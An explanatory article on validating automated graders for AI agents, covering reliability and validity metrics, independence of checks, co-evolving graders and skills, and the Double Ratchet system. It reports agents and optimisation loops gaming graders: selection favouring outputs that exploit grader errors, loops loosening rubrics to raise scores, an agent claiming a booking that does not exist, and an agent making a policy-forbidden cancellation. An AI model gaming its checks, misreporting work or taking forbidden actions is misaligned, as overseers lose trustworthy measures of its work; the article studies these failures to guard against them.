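# Independent validation of automated graders for AI agents

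## What is an automated grader, and what makes a check on it independent?

An automated grader is a program, a rubric or a language model that judges an AI agent's work without a human. An agent here is a language model that can call tools. Given a request, it looks up information and changes records or files until it stops or hands the task back. Developers run agents on far more tasks than people could mark, so they rely on graders to assess how good an agent is and whether the latest change helped. Research papers also call graders evaluators, metrics, judges, reviewers or verifiers.

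In 2026 several research groups began revising the grader in the same loop that improves the agent, a process they call co-evolution. This makes it easy to confuse whether the agent improved with whether the grader's verdicts are correct. An agent can improve under a poor grader, and its score can also rise while its work stays as bad as before.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an episode from tau2-bench, a public benchmark with simulated customers. A customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy did not allow it, so the agent should have refused, but it called the tool `cancel_reservation` and the database recorded the cancellation. The conversation ended politely. The full record of the episode, with every message, tool call and result, is the agent's trajectory.

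Many agents also load skills, which are stored instructions or procedures for a kind of task, often written by a model. In *CoEvoSkills*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) contrast tools, which are single self-contained functions, with skills, which cover professional work with several steps. The airline agent has a tool for cancelling. A skill for cancellations might instruct it to look up the booking, compare it with the policy, and call the tool only if the conditions hold. A skill can be as simple as a text file. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), for example, checks whether the agent opened the expected file, SKILL.md. Developers can rewrite such a file without retraining the model, which makes skills convenient to improve automatically.

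### Kinds of grader

The most basic grader is ordinary code that runs a test suite on a program the agent wrote, or compares the final state of a database with the correct one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that the final state matters because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. In the airline episode, the benchmark's own end-state check correctly returns a fail because the database contains a cancellation that should not be there.

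Code is cheap and repeatable, but it is also rigid. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, tested several graders on 153 data-analysis tasks with numerical answers, of which the agent had solved 72. A grader that took the last number in the agent's output as its answer recognised only 19 of the 72. Better code for locating the answer raised this to 62, and adding a language model raised it to 70. None of these graders accepted any of the 81 wrong answers. (The single annotator who assigned the reference labels could see the automated grades during part of the work, which may flatter the graders a little.)

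An end-state check can also miss a failure outside the state it inspects. Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, tested a travel planner whose users changed their minds partway through. In three of the four failures they found, the agent stored the new details correctly but repeated the old ones in its final message, so a check of the stored itinerary would have passed.

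For work of this kind, developers usually turn to a model judge, a language model that reads the trajectory or the final answer and applies instructions or a rubric. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, uses one for 90 of its 100 tasks because fixed string checks fail on free text. A model judge's verdicts are less predictable than those of a fixed check. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even when advanced models applied fine-grained rubrics, and weaker models were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In Im's airline episode, the model judge passed the forbidden cancellation.

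A model judge normally works from the text its developer supplies. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a newer type that runs its own checks before giving a verdict. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a budget workbook that needs correct payers, consistent expense totals and after-tax revenue. Their grader's initial checks covered labels and headers, which can all be present even when the sums are wrong. A revised version retrieved the expense and revenue cells so that the totals could be recomputed. Such checks give the judge better evidence, but Lin, Chen and colleagues still found cases where their grader misread what it had retrieved.

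### Measuring, choosing and training

How much a grader's errors matter depends on its use. If a developer wants to know what share of tasks an agent completes, a lenient grader gives a figure that is too high. If the developer is choosing between versions of the agent, only their order matters. In *ScaleEvals* (2026), human reviewers corrected an automated grader's verdicts on 525 attempts by five robot control policies. Every policy's score fell, but the order of the five did not change, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.99. The grader was therefore adequate for picking the best of these five policies, but not for reporting how well they performed. For Google's model judges, Melnyk and Dai similarly advise trusting differences between runs more than any single score.

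This advice holds only if the grader is about equally lenient towards every version. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines systems that drop a skill once it stops helping, and points out that the guarantee behind this procedure assumes an unbiased signal about which skills failed. This is a strong assumption, because model judges tend to have systematic biases.

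The third use is training, where the verdict becomes the reward. *WebGrader* (2026) planted faults in working web applications, improved a grader's ability to tell clean applications from faulty ones, froze the grader, and then used its verdicts to train a model by reinforcement learning. A wrong pass does more damage in training than in a report, because it rewards the model for failed work. The next section explains how using a grader's verdicts as rewards can make them less reliable.

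### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same work again, and valid if that verdict is right. Developers can measure reliability without knowing any correct answers, so it is easier to report than validity and tempting to use in its place.

Im's study of 2,160 airline and retail episodes shows that a grader can be consistent with itself and still often disagree with a separate check. A judge running on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, graded each episode twice and repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's end-state check on only 56.2% of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the check failed, and failed only 17 that the check passed. It was consistently lenient rather than erratic, since an erratic judge would also have disagreed with itself.

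The end-state check can also be wrong, so Im had two people label whether the agent handled the task correctly in 120 of the episodes. When weighted to represent the whole set, their labels matched the end-state check 81.8% of the time and the model judge 58.4% of the time.

Validity also depends on the question, so a grader can be fairly valid for task success and useless for policy compliance on the same episodes. The same two people labelled whether the agent had complied with the airline's or shop's policy, and none of the four automated graders in the study did better on this than labelling every episode "compliant".

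Some benchmarks now report the two properties separately. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested repeatability by having its grading agent mark a fixed set of submissions three times. It separately compared the agent's verdicts with human labels on 732 rubric items and found 96.86% agreement. That is far better than Im's judge did, though the questions were narrower and the agent was given evidence from the task environment.

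### A worked example: 1,000 runs

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, each an attempt at one task, and truly succeeds in 300. The grader passes 270 of the 300 successes and 70 of the 700 failures.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Agent failed | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The reported pass rate is 340 out of 1,000, or 34%, while the true success rate is 30%. The four-point gap understates the grader's errors, because its 70 false passes (failed work that it accepts) are partly offset by 30 successes that it rejects. More than one in five of the 340 passing runs are failures, and knowing the true success rate would not identify which ones.

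The true-pass rate is the share of good work that the grader accepts, here 270 out of 300, or 90%. It is of little use on its own, because a grader that passes everything scores 100%. The false-pass rate is the share of failed work that the grader accepts, here 70 out of 700, or 10%. It matters more for most of what follows, but it doesn't reflect how common failure is. If the agent failed only 100 times in 1,000, the same 10% would mean 10 false passes instead of 70.

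Raw agreement counts all correct verdicts: 270 plus 630, or 90%. It sounds impressive until one notices that a grader which fails every run would agree with the truth 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how much agreement would arise if the grader kept its 34% pass rate but handed out its verdicts without regard to the work. Chance would then produce

0.34 × 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.564,

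and kappa is the share of the remaining room that the grader actually fills:

(0.90 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) ≈ 0.77.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Kappa does not distinguish a lenient grader from a strict one. A grader that passed 230 of the 300 successes and 30 of the 700 failures would also be correct on 90% of runs, with a kappa of about 0.75, but its false-pass rate would be 4% instead of 10%. Kappa also changes with task difficulty. If the original grader still passed 90% of successes and 10% of failures, but the agent succeeded only 50 times in 1,000, raw agreement would stay at 90% while kappa would drop to about 0.43.

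The same arithmetic shows when a lenient grader can still rank agents. If *p* is the true success rate, the reported rate is

0.10 + 0.80 × *p*.

If an agent's true success rate rises from 30% to 40%, its success rate as measured by the grader rises from 34% to 42%. The gain shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better agent still scores higher. This result assumes that the grader passes 90% of successful runs and 10% of failed runs for both versions of the agent.

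Real graders can look much like the invented one. *ShellBench* compared its judge with human annotators on 278 decisions about single criteria. The judge and the annotators agreed on 250, or 89.9%, with a kappa of 0.75. The judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators marked as failed, a false-pass rate of 16%. The researchers chose the sample partly by the judge's verdicts, so the rate across all decisions could differ.

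Im's judge, by contrast, passed nearly everything. The paper reports that 39.9% of all episodes were false passes on task correctness. By the weighted human labels, about 43% of episodes were failures, so the false-pass rate as defined above is roughly 92%. The judge also passed about 97% of the good work.

### Four senses of independence

To find out whether a grader is right, someone has to compare its verdicts with another source. That source adds information only if it tends to make different mistakes. Moving the grader into separate software does not guarantee this. Melnyk and Dai's rule is that "the optimizer never grades its own work", and in their system a separate service scores each proposed fix. But in the travel-planner test, the coding agent that proposed the fix had also written the custom rubric that the service applied. Whether such a check counts as independent depends on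 which of four meanings of "independent" one uses.

A check on a grader can be independent of the data, meaning that nobody used its examples to build, tune or select the grader. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Double Ratchet, a system that evolves a grader and an agent's skills together. Ten labelled examples, called the anchor, guide the choice between versions of the grader, and a separate locked set is used to measure the result. For programming tasks, unit tests score the work on the locked set. Report writing has no correct answers, so the researchers scored the locked reports with a rubric. In one of their comparison runs, the agent's skills had evolved against that same rubric. Although the reports in the locked set were new, a skill that raised the rubric score without improving the report would have looked just as good there.

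A check can also be independent in that it uses a different model from the original grader. The hope is that models with different training miss different errors. Im tried this on 11 episodes in which human annotators had confirmed a forbidden change to the database. The original judge passed all 11. A judge using the strongest model in the study did better, but it still worked from the same kind of transcript and passed 6. When the policy document was added, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly.

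A check is independent in method if it reaches its verdict in a different way, for example by running code or asking a person instead of prompting a model. Im's simplest grader uses no model. It compares whether the database changed with whether the task called for a change. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it cannot tell whether a permitted change had the right content.

A different method can still depend on the same model. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on business tasks with deterministic code rather than a model judge. But a language model turns the rubric into that code, and six reviewer agents then vote on each group of tasks. All the agents in the construction pipeline run on GPT-5.5, each with its own context. If GPT-5.5 tends to misread a certain kind of business rule, the error could enter a test and get past all six reviewers, so their agreement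 is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent reviewers.

In the reverse arrangement, the grader shares a model with the agent it grades, but the check on the grader does not. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a human rater checked a model judge, and in one setting the agent, the judge and the simulated user all ran on gpt-4.1.

Finally, a check can be independent of the people who gain from a high score. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found faults in the grading, including a rule that rejected 96.12 where the expected answer was 96.124991…. After corrections and a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score rose to 95%. The correction looks right, and the check used a different method from the grader, since a person reviewed grades that code had produced.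 But that person worked for the company that stood to gain, and a developer has more reason to look for good work that a grader failed than for bad work that it passed.

Im's human labels have the same weakness, though it is less serious. The two annotators saw neither the graders' verdicts nor the benchmark's correct answers, so their labels are independent of the graders in data, model and method. But one annotator was Im, who had designed one of the graders under test, and the other was a colleague from the same organisation. Im lists the shared employer as a threat to the study's validity. How far such labels can be trusted also depends on how well human reviewers agree with each other, which a later section examines.

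## Why does a grader become less reliable when it changes together with the agent?

Developers have good reasons to revise a grader. A rubric covers only the qualities its author thought of, and once an agent does well on those, the rubric is no longer useful for improving it. *DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical rubric that rewards accuracy and clarity but has no criterion for warning patients when a treatment is unsafe for them. Two clear and accurate answers then score the same even if only one contains the warning. Some tasks have no grader at all. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks exist for reviewing scientific papers and grading proofs, but not for writing papers or proofs.

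There is also evidence that revising the grader helps. DecoEvo edits the agent's written skill and the instructions a model follows to write a rubric for each question, without changing the models themselves. Revising both texts raised the average score on five benchmarks by 1.7 to 3.1 points more than revising the skill alone, depending on the model. These scores came from the benchmarks' own rubrics, which DecoEvo did not use when making its revisions. Extra computation does not explain much of the gain. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, giving the version with unchanged rubric instructions a similar amount of computation added about half a point, while revising the rubric instructions added 1.6 to 3.6 points.

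Iacob and colleagues' system rewrites the code of agents and graders. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, it added an evolving code reviewer to the search for a better coding agent. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, while the agent from a search with fixed evaluation passed 75.0%. Both figures come from the benchmark's tests, so a lenient reviewer could not have inflated them. But the search with fixed evaluation had no such reviewer, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from revising the reviewer rather than from adding one.

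### The argument for a fixed grader

Other developers keep the grader fixed and separate from whatever proposes improvements. In GDPevo, the benchmark of business tasks, an agent learns from five tasks and then attempts five held-out ones that combine the same business rules in new ways. The grading code stays the same while the agent's skills change, so a higher score can't come from an easier grader. Zhou and colleagues argue that this setup makes scores reproducible and lets a developer trace each failure to a particular broken rule.

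They deal with saturation by changing the tasks instead. Their pipeline keeps a group of tasks only if a test agent still scores below 80% after learning from the training tasks. It generated 120 new tasks in under two days. With this help, the agents' held-out accuracy rose by up to 16.44 percentage points but stayed far below the 91.6% that a fully informed agent reached.

Melnyk and Dai argue that an optimiser must not grade its own work because it would learn to exploit the metric, but they do not test this rule against letting the optimiser grade itself. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also separates grading from the work. It copies the rubric into the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read the criteria and tailor its work to them.

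These arguments are strong, but they don't apply to every task. GDPevo can grade with fixed code because it was built from tasks with complete, checkable rules, which research reports and medical consultations don't have. Keeping a grader fixed also prevents only the problems that come from revising it, so an agent can still exploit a grader that never changes.

### Selection favours outputs that exploit the grader's errors

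Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of a skill and keeps the one with the highest score. That version may have won because the agent does better work with it, or because the grader accepts the kinds of failures the agent makes with it. Choosing by score rewards both, even if the agent has no intention to cheat. As the search goes on and real improvements become harder to find, a larger share of each gain tends to come from the grader's errors.

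*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect for reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses to predict which ones people prefer. Instead of human labels, the researchers used the preferences of a "gold" reward model to train smaller proxy models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

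Gao and colleagues then optimised responses against the proxy, either with reinforcement learning, which retrains the model that writes the responses, or with best-of-*n*, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score first rose and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising. A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, but in their experiments this gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

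Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Let *K* be the distance between the optimised model's responses and the original model's (their KL divergence), and let *M* be the number of comparisons in the data. In their simplified setting, the true quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The average gain in true quality can then be at most

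σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The first term in the minimum limits the gain because a model that stays close to its original behaviour cannot be very selective. The second limits it because the comparisons provide information only about the responses in them. *M* pairs contain at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt, and even the best of these is better than average by only a limited amount. Once *K* passes roughly log(*pM*), a model that moves further from the original cannot raise this limit, but it can still exploit the proxy's errors.

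The distance that the data can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the distance requires squaring that number. By this rule, a thousand relevant comparisons support a *K* of about 7, and a million support 14. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Both studies used a model as the gold standard, so they measured departure from a stronger model's preferences and not directly from people's.

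Both concern reward models of the kind used in training. But best-of-*n* only picks the highest-scoring candidate, without retraining anything, as a developer does when choosing between versions of a skill. The effect should therefore carry over to skills and prompts, though the measured quantities may not. In either setting, the grader's score climbs steadily, while an outside measure rises with it at first and then flattens or falls, so the turning point can't be detected from the grader's score alone.

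### The 1,000 runs after optimisation

In the earlier example, an agent succeeded in 300 of 1,000 runs, and the grader passed 270 of the successes and 70 of the 700 failures. Suppose there were two kinds of failure. In 525 runs the work was visibly incomplete, and the grader rejected all of them. In the other 175 the work looked finished but was wrong, and the grader passed 40% of them (70 runs).

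The developer now rewrites the agent's skill many times and keeps whichever version scores highest. The agent still succeeds 300 times, but all 700 failures now look finished. The grader has not changed and still accepts 40% of failures that look finished.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Agent failed | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

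The reported success rate has risen from 34% to 55% without a single additional success. Half of all passes are now false (280 of 550). The grader agrees with the truth on 69% of runs, slightly less often than a grader that fails everything. Chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.48, so kappa falls from 0.77 to

(0.69 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.40.

A developer who corrected the new score using the grader's error rates from before the optimisation would get an even less accurate estimate. Solving 0.10 + 0.80 × *p* = 0.55 gives an estimated success rate of 56%, nearly twice the true rate.

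False passes also make it harder for the loop to correct itself. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* studies a system that retires a skill if its observed pass rate is 45% or lower after at least 24 trials. With the original error rates, the system retires skills that truly succeed less than about 44% of the time. With a false-pass rate of 40%, a skill whose true success rate is *p* has an observed pass rate of 0.40 + 0.50 × *p*, so the system retires only skills that truly succeed 10% of the time or less. Above a false-pass rate of 45%, it retires nothing, however many trials it runs.

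Random errors do less harm. If the grader is right more often than wrong and is equally likely to flip a pass or a fail, observed pass rates move towards 50%, but a bad skill still falls below the threshold after enough trials.

The researchers tested this by adding false passes to the verdicts of an exact, rule-based grader while a loop edited an agent's skills. On one set of report-writing tasks, the number of skills retired for poor performance fell from about seven per run to none once the false-pass rate reached 45%. Random noise left the number at about seven. On task sets with many failures, the agent's true score held up even though the loop had stopped retiring skills, so the problem did not show in the overall score. The researchers injected the bias themselves, so the experiment does not show how a loop makes a grader lenient.

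### A revised grader can be easier to satisfy

A loop that can edit the grader has an easier way to raise the score than improving the agent. It can drop a difficult criterion or loosen its wording, or add a criterion that the agent already meets. Each of these edits raises the average without changing the agent's work. A loop that accepts grader edits because the agent's score went up will tend to accept edits like these.

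Chen and colleagues tested this with a second version of their system. It proposed the same kinds of edits to the rubric instructions but accepted them based on the agent's score under the resulting rubrics. Across three models and five benchmarks, the skills from this version did worse than skills developed under fixed rubric instructions in 13 of 15 cases. In seven cases, they did worse than no optimised skill at all. On a separate set of HealthBench questions, the score under the official rubric peaked and then declined, while the loop's own score was still 89.1 at the last checkpoint.

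The rubrics had also become worse. With GPT-4o on HealthBench, rubrics from the fixed instructions contained 37.8% of the official criteria, and those from the score-driven loop contained 32.1%. The share of rubric criteria that matched an official one also fell, from 54.2% to 47.5%. This fits the explanation that the loop discarded requirements the agent found hard.

The damage to the agent was moderate, at 0.8 to 1.5 points on average compared with the fixed instructions. Chen and colleagues used the score-driven version as a comparison for their own method, so they had little reason to make it perform well. Still, they ran each version five times, and on HealthBench with GPT-4o both used about the same computation. This is the most direct evidence here on edits to skills and rubrics, as opposed to model training. Zhang and colleagues' Double Ratchet reports a more extreme result. Without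 the safeguards on grader selection, it ended up with a grader that passed 94% to 100% of what it graded.

A developer can look for this problem by grading the same stored outputs with the old and new versions of the grader. If the new version gives higher scores, the change of grader accounts for at least part of the agent's gain. The new version may still be right, because the old one may have been too strict. Only comparing both versions' grades with correct verdicts can show which is better.

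### Grader and agent can share blind spots

A model judge can be wrong about the same things as the agent, even before any optimisation. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for building graders mostly from deterministic checks. Zheng and Hsu warn that the agent and the lenient grader in their own study may share biases because both came from the same model family. A later section covers how much different models' errors overlap.

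The overlap is greatest when the agent's own answers become the reference. *R-Zero* (2025) trains two models together without human labels. A Challenger writes problems, and a Solver learns to answer them. The Solver attempts each problem several times, and its most frequent answer becomes the training label. Voting filters out occasional errors but reinforces consistent ones. If the Solver reaches the right answer in 40% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 60%, adding attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to become the label.

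As training went on, the Challenger's problems became harder and the Solver's labels became less accurate. VentureBeat reported that label accuracy, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Training still made the Solver better at solving problems. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning.

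Such decay is not inevitable. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model also trains on labels it produces itself, but the labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as training moved to harder problems. The model's repeated answers also agreed with each other more often. A likely reason is that this method selects which labels to train on and works up from easy problems, whereas R-Zero's Challenger keeps producing problems at the edge of the Solver's ability. Both methods change a model's weights, so a loop that only edits skills might behave differently.

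Model judges may also favour text written by their own model, a bias known as self-preference. Iacob and colleagues addressed it in experiments with AI-written scientific papers. Whenever a new reviewing agent replaced an old one, they collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with machine-written and human-written papers. But equal strictness is right only if the two groups are equally good, and the method also penalises reviewers for accepting any good papers in the collection. A gap between human and machine writing also doesn't prove self-preference in the narrow sense, because a judge may favour fluent machine text from any source. Separating these two biases requires equally good papers from different models.

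Tracking scores over time may not reveal blind spots that the grader shares with the agent. The score can be too high from the first round, repeated grading gives the same result, and a second judge from the same model family may well agree.

### The remaining failures move out of the grader's reach

A grader can become less reliable even when the agent really is improving and nobody is exploiting the grader. The agent first stops making the mistakes the grader detects, because those are the ones it gets feedback on. As a result, the mistakes the grader misses make up a growing share of those that remain.

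In the 1,000-run example, suppose that better skills turn 500 of the 525 visibly incomplete runs into successes. The agent now succeeds 800 times and fails 200 times, and 175 of those failures look finished. The grader still passes 70 of those 175, but its false-pass rate has risen from 10% to 35% and kappa has dropped from 0.77 to about 0.54, even though the grader hasn't changed. A false-pass rate depends on the mix of failures, so a measurement made on last month's runs may no longer hold.

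Zhang and colleagues saw a similar shift on Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark for writing SQL database queries. At first, most failed queries did not compile, which code can easily detect, and the grader that their system evolved agreed with the correct verdicts on 85% of held-out outputs. They then added a full description of the database to the agent's prompt. The agent's initial success rate nearly doubled, and most remaining failures were queries that ran without error but returned the wrong values. The grader that the system evolved for these outputs agreed with the correct verdicts only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

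The comparison is unusually clear because the tasks and the method stayed the same. However, the researchers' change to the prompt shifted the failures, rather than the co-evolution itself. The score the loop used to choose between graders also kept rising in the second case, so the grader's low value could not be seen from the loop's own records. A developer might see scores level off near the top while users continue to report faults.

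### Scores from different grader versions stop being comparable

If an agent scores 34% under one grader and a later agent scores 55% under a revised one, both the agent and the grader have changed, and the difference in scores cannot show how much each contributed to the gain. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat changes in their loop's own score as changes in quality, and compare checkpoints only under the fixed official rubric.

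The problem also affects decisions inside the loop, because a search that keeps old scores may select an old agent that a lenient grader scored highly over a better agent that a stricter grader scored. Iacob and colleagues avoid this by dividing the search into periods, each with one frozen grader. A new grader can replace the old one only at the end of a period, and only if it scores better on labelled examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old grader. An agent's score can therefore jump between periods even if the agent hasn't changed.

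Deleting scores creates a lot of extra work, because old agents must be graded again before the search can compare them with new ones. Iacob and colleagues save the agents' outputs and re-grade them only when needed. They also place the boundaries increasingly far apart. If each boundary comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, re-grading everything at every boundary adds at most twice the search's total number of evaluations. If everything were re-graded after every evaluation, the number of re-gradings would grow with the square of that total.

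A grader can have this problem even if nobody deliberately revises it. The standard judges in Melnyk and Dai's system write new criteria for each case on every run. Melnyk and Dai therefore used an additional rubric with fixed categories to check whether their travel planner respected changes of plan. With this rubric, they found that the share of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5% after a fix. The standard judges' blended scores could not have isolated that improvement.

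*sudo L7* records a separate verdict on each criterion and applies the weights afterwards. If its developers change the weights, they can keep scores comparable by recalculating the old ones, without grading anything again. If they change how the grader decides whether a criterion is met, they still have to grade the old work again. Regrading makes the scores comparable, but the new verdicts may still be wrong.

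## How can a grader and an agent's skills be evolved together from ten labelled examples?

Zhang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and HSBC published Double Ratchet in July 2026 for tasks that have no reliable automatic grader. Because there is no existing grader to beat, they measure the agent's improvement with an evolved grader as a fraction of the improvement that correct verdicts would have produced.

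### Three sets of tasks

The system uses three separate sets of tasks. The training set is the largest and has no labels. The agent practises on these tasks, and the evolved grader determines which attempts count as failures that new skills should address.

The anchor has ten items, five good and five bad. Each has a reference answer, and a teacher model labels outputs as pass or fail by comparing them with that answer. The search for a grader uses no other supervision.

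The researchers used the locked set to measure the result. They checked programs with unit tests, reports with a rubric, and database queries against stored query results.

The system also relied on human input beyond the ten labels. Zhang and colleagues wrote nine to eleven starting checks for each kind of task, which they describe as an afternoon's work, and the system sorts failures into a fixed list of types. They chose the programming and database tasks by running the agent five times on every candidate task and grading those attempts against the correct answers. A developer with only ten labels could not repeat this screening, although it was not used to train the grader.

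### Detectors that each look for one defect

Double Ratchet is based on the assumption that people can usually point out what is wrong with a piece of work even when they cannot define good work. Its grader combines small detectors, each of which checks for one kind of defect, such as a program that crashes, and returns "defect", "clean" or "abstain". Some detectors only read the output, some run it, and some ask a language model one narrow question. A pass means only that the grader found no known defect, so the work may still be incorrect.

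Detectors combine in three ways. An "or" reports a defect if any of its parts does, and an "and" reports one only if all of them do. A K-of-k vote reports a defect if at least K of its k parts do. The combination ignores any part that abstains, and it abstains if every part does. A fixed check of basic structure, such as whether the code parses, runs alongside every grader, and the search cannot remove it.

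One grader that evolved for programming tasks was

`(any spec_mismatch crash returns_not_print_only)`

where `any` means "or". Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The agent's function sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element. Given 3, 5 and 5 it returns 5, but the right answer is 3.

The code parses and runs, so `crash` returns "clean". Going by its name, `returns_not_print_only` checks that the function returns its answer instead of just printing it, so it also returns "clean". `spec_mismatch` uses a model to check whether the code does what the task says. If the model detects that the function ignores the word "distinct", this detector returns "defect". `any` needs only one defect, so the grader then correctly fails the function.

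The other two detectors found nothing wrong with this function, so the verdict depends on a single model judge, `spec_mismatch`. The grader would have passed the function if that judge had abstained or missed the duplicates. The same would have happened if the grader had combined the detectors with "and" or required two of the three to report a defect. Zhang and colleagues prefer deterministic detectors to avoid blind spots shared with the agent, but this helps only with defects that such detectors can find.

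### How detectors enter and leave the pool

A round of grader evolution begins with anchor items that the current grader passes despite their "fail" label, and unlabelled training outputs on which the detectors disagree or all abstain. The system groups these outputs by type of failure, and a model writes a new detector for each type that recurs.

Every new detector must pass a "birth gate". It must report a defect on at least half of the outputs that prompted it and report none on outputs known to be good. The gate rejected the great majority of proposed detectors in the experiments.

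If a labelled mistake prompted the detector, the system can use it in a grader straight away. If only unlabelled outputs prompted it, the detector becomes a "shadow". The system runs it in every round and records its verdicts, but no grader may include it. This restriction is sensible because a disagreement between detectors does not show which one is right. The system promotes a shadow once its verdicts demonstrably improve agreement with the anchor.

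The system works out how much worse the current grader would be without each detector. After a grace period of two rounds, it retires any detector that contributes nothing or makes the grader worse. The final graders had between one and three detectors each.

### Choosing between versions of the grader

A language model proposes new combinations of detectors, and the system also alters and recombines the best earlier ones. Stored verdicts make this cheap, since testing a new combination mostly means looking up what each detector returned. The system keeps the candidate with the highest value of

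`S(e) = A_dev(e) · A_train(e)^w − λC(e)`

Here `e` is a candidate grader. `A_dev(e)` is the share of anchor labels it agrees with (the researchers call the anchor "dev"). `A_train(e)` is its agreement, on unlabelled training outputs, with the majority of the detectors that give a verdict. `C(e)` is the candidate's size, and the small constant `λ` sets the penalty for size. The exponent `w` controls how much agreement with the other detectors counts. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 for programs and database queries and to 0.25 for reports, where they considered the detectors' majority a weaker guide.

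One candidate might match all ten anchor labels but agree with the majority on only half of the training outputs. Another might get one anchor label wrong but agree with the majority on 80% of the outputs. Without the size penalty, they score as follows.

| `A_dev` | `A_train` | `S` at `w` = 1 | `S` at `w` = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

At `w` = 1, the candidate with one wrong label wins easily, and would still win if its majority agreement were 0.56. At `w` = 0.25, it needs a majority agreement of about 0.76, and its lead in the table is so small that it would lose if its size penalty were 0.01 larger than its rival's.

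The majority term guards against a grader that fits the ten examples by luck and behaves erratically elsewhere. But if most detectors overlook a defect, a candidate that catches it loses points on every training output where the defect occurs. The rule therefore works against detectors that find new defects, unless the anchor contains an example of the defect.

The system also never selects a grader that gives no usable verdict on the anchor, or one that passes everything, fails everything or always abstains. A later section describes what happened without these safeguards. The formula does not reward a grader for giving the agent high scores, so the system avoids the most direct way in which Chen and colleagues' score-driven loop made its rubrics worse.

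### Alternating between grader and skills

Grader phases of 15, 8, 5 and 2 rounds alternate with four skill phases of 25 rounds each. The grader gets the most rounds early, when the skill loop most needs a grader that covers many kinds of failure.

In its skill phases, Double Ratchet uses a loop that *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had tested with correct verdicts. For each task, a model selects at most one skill, the agent attempts the task, and the grader passes or fails the attempt. A model then labels the failures by pattern. Once at least three failures share a pattern, another model call writes a skill to address it.

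The loop retires skills whose pass rate is 45% or less, as described earlier, although *Ratchet*'s default settings require 100 trials rather than 24. The researchers call the underlying measure (successes minus failures, as a share of trials) the skill's contribution, but it does not compare the agent's results with and without the skill. A skill that raised success on difficult tasks from 25% to 40% would still qualify for retirement.

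In Double Ratchet, the evolved grader supplies these passes and failures. Its false passes hide problems from the skill writer and keep bad skills in use. If it fails good work, the skill writer may try to fix something that was not broken.

The evolved grader never scores the agent on the locked set, so a lenient grader can slow or misdirect learning but cannot inflate the reported improvement. This lets the experiments measure the agent's progress separately from the grader's accuracy.

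### How much of the improvement survived

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of task. The agent wrote short Python functions for MBPP+, SQL queries on large company databases for Spider 2.0-Snow, and sections of analyst reports from prepared evidence.

Both loops used Claude Opus 4.7 for every role, including the agent, the skill writer, the teacher that labelled the anchor and the model-based detectors. The anchor labels are therefore not independent of the agent's model, although the teacher had reference answers to compare with. A separate check of the finished reports used Opus 4.8. The agent was a single model call without tools, so the results provide little evidence about agents that act over many steps.

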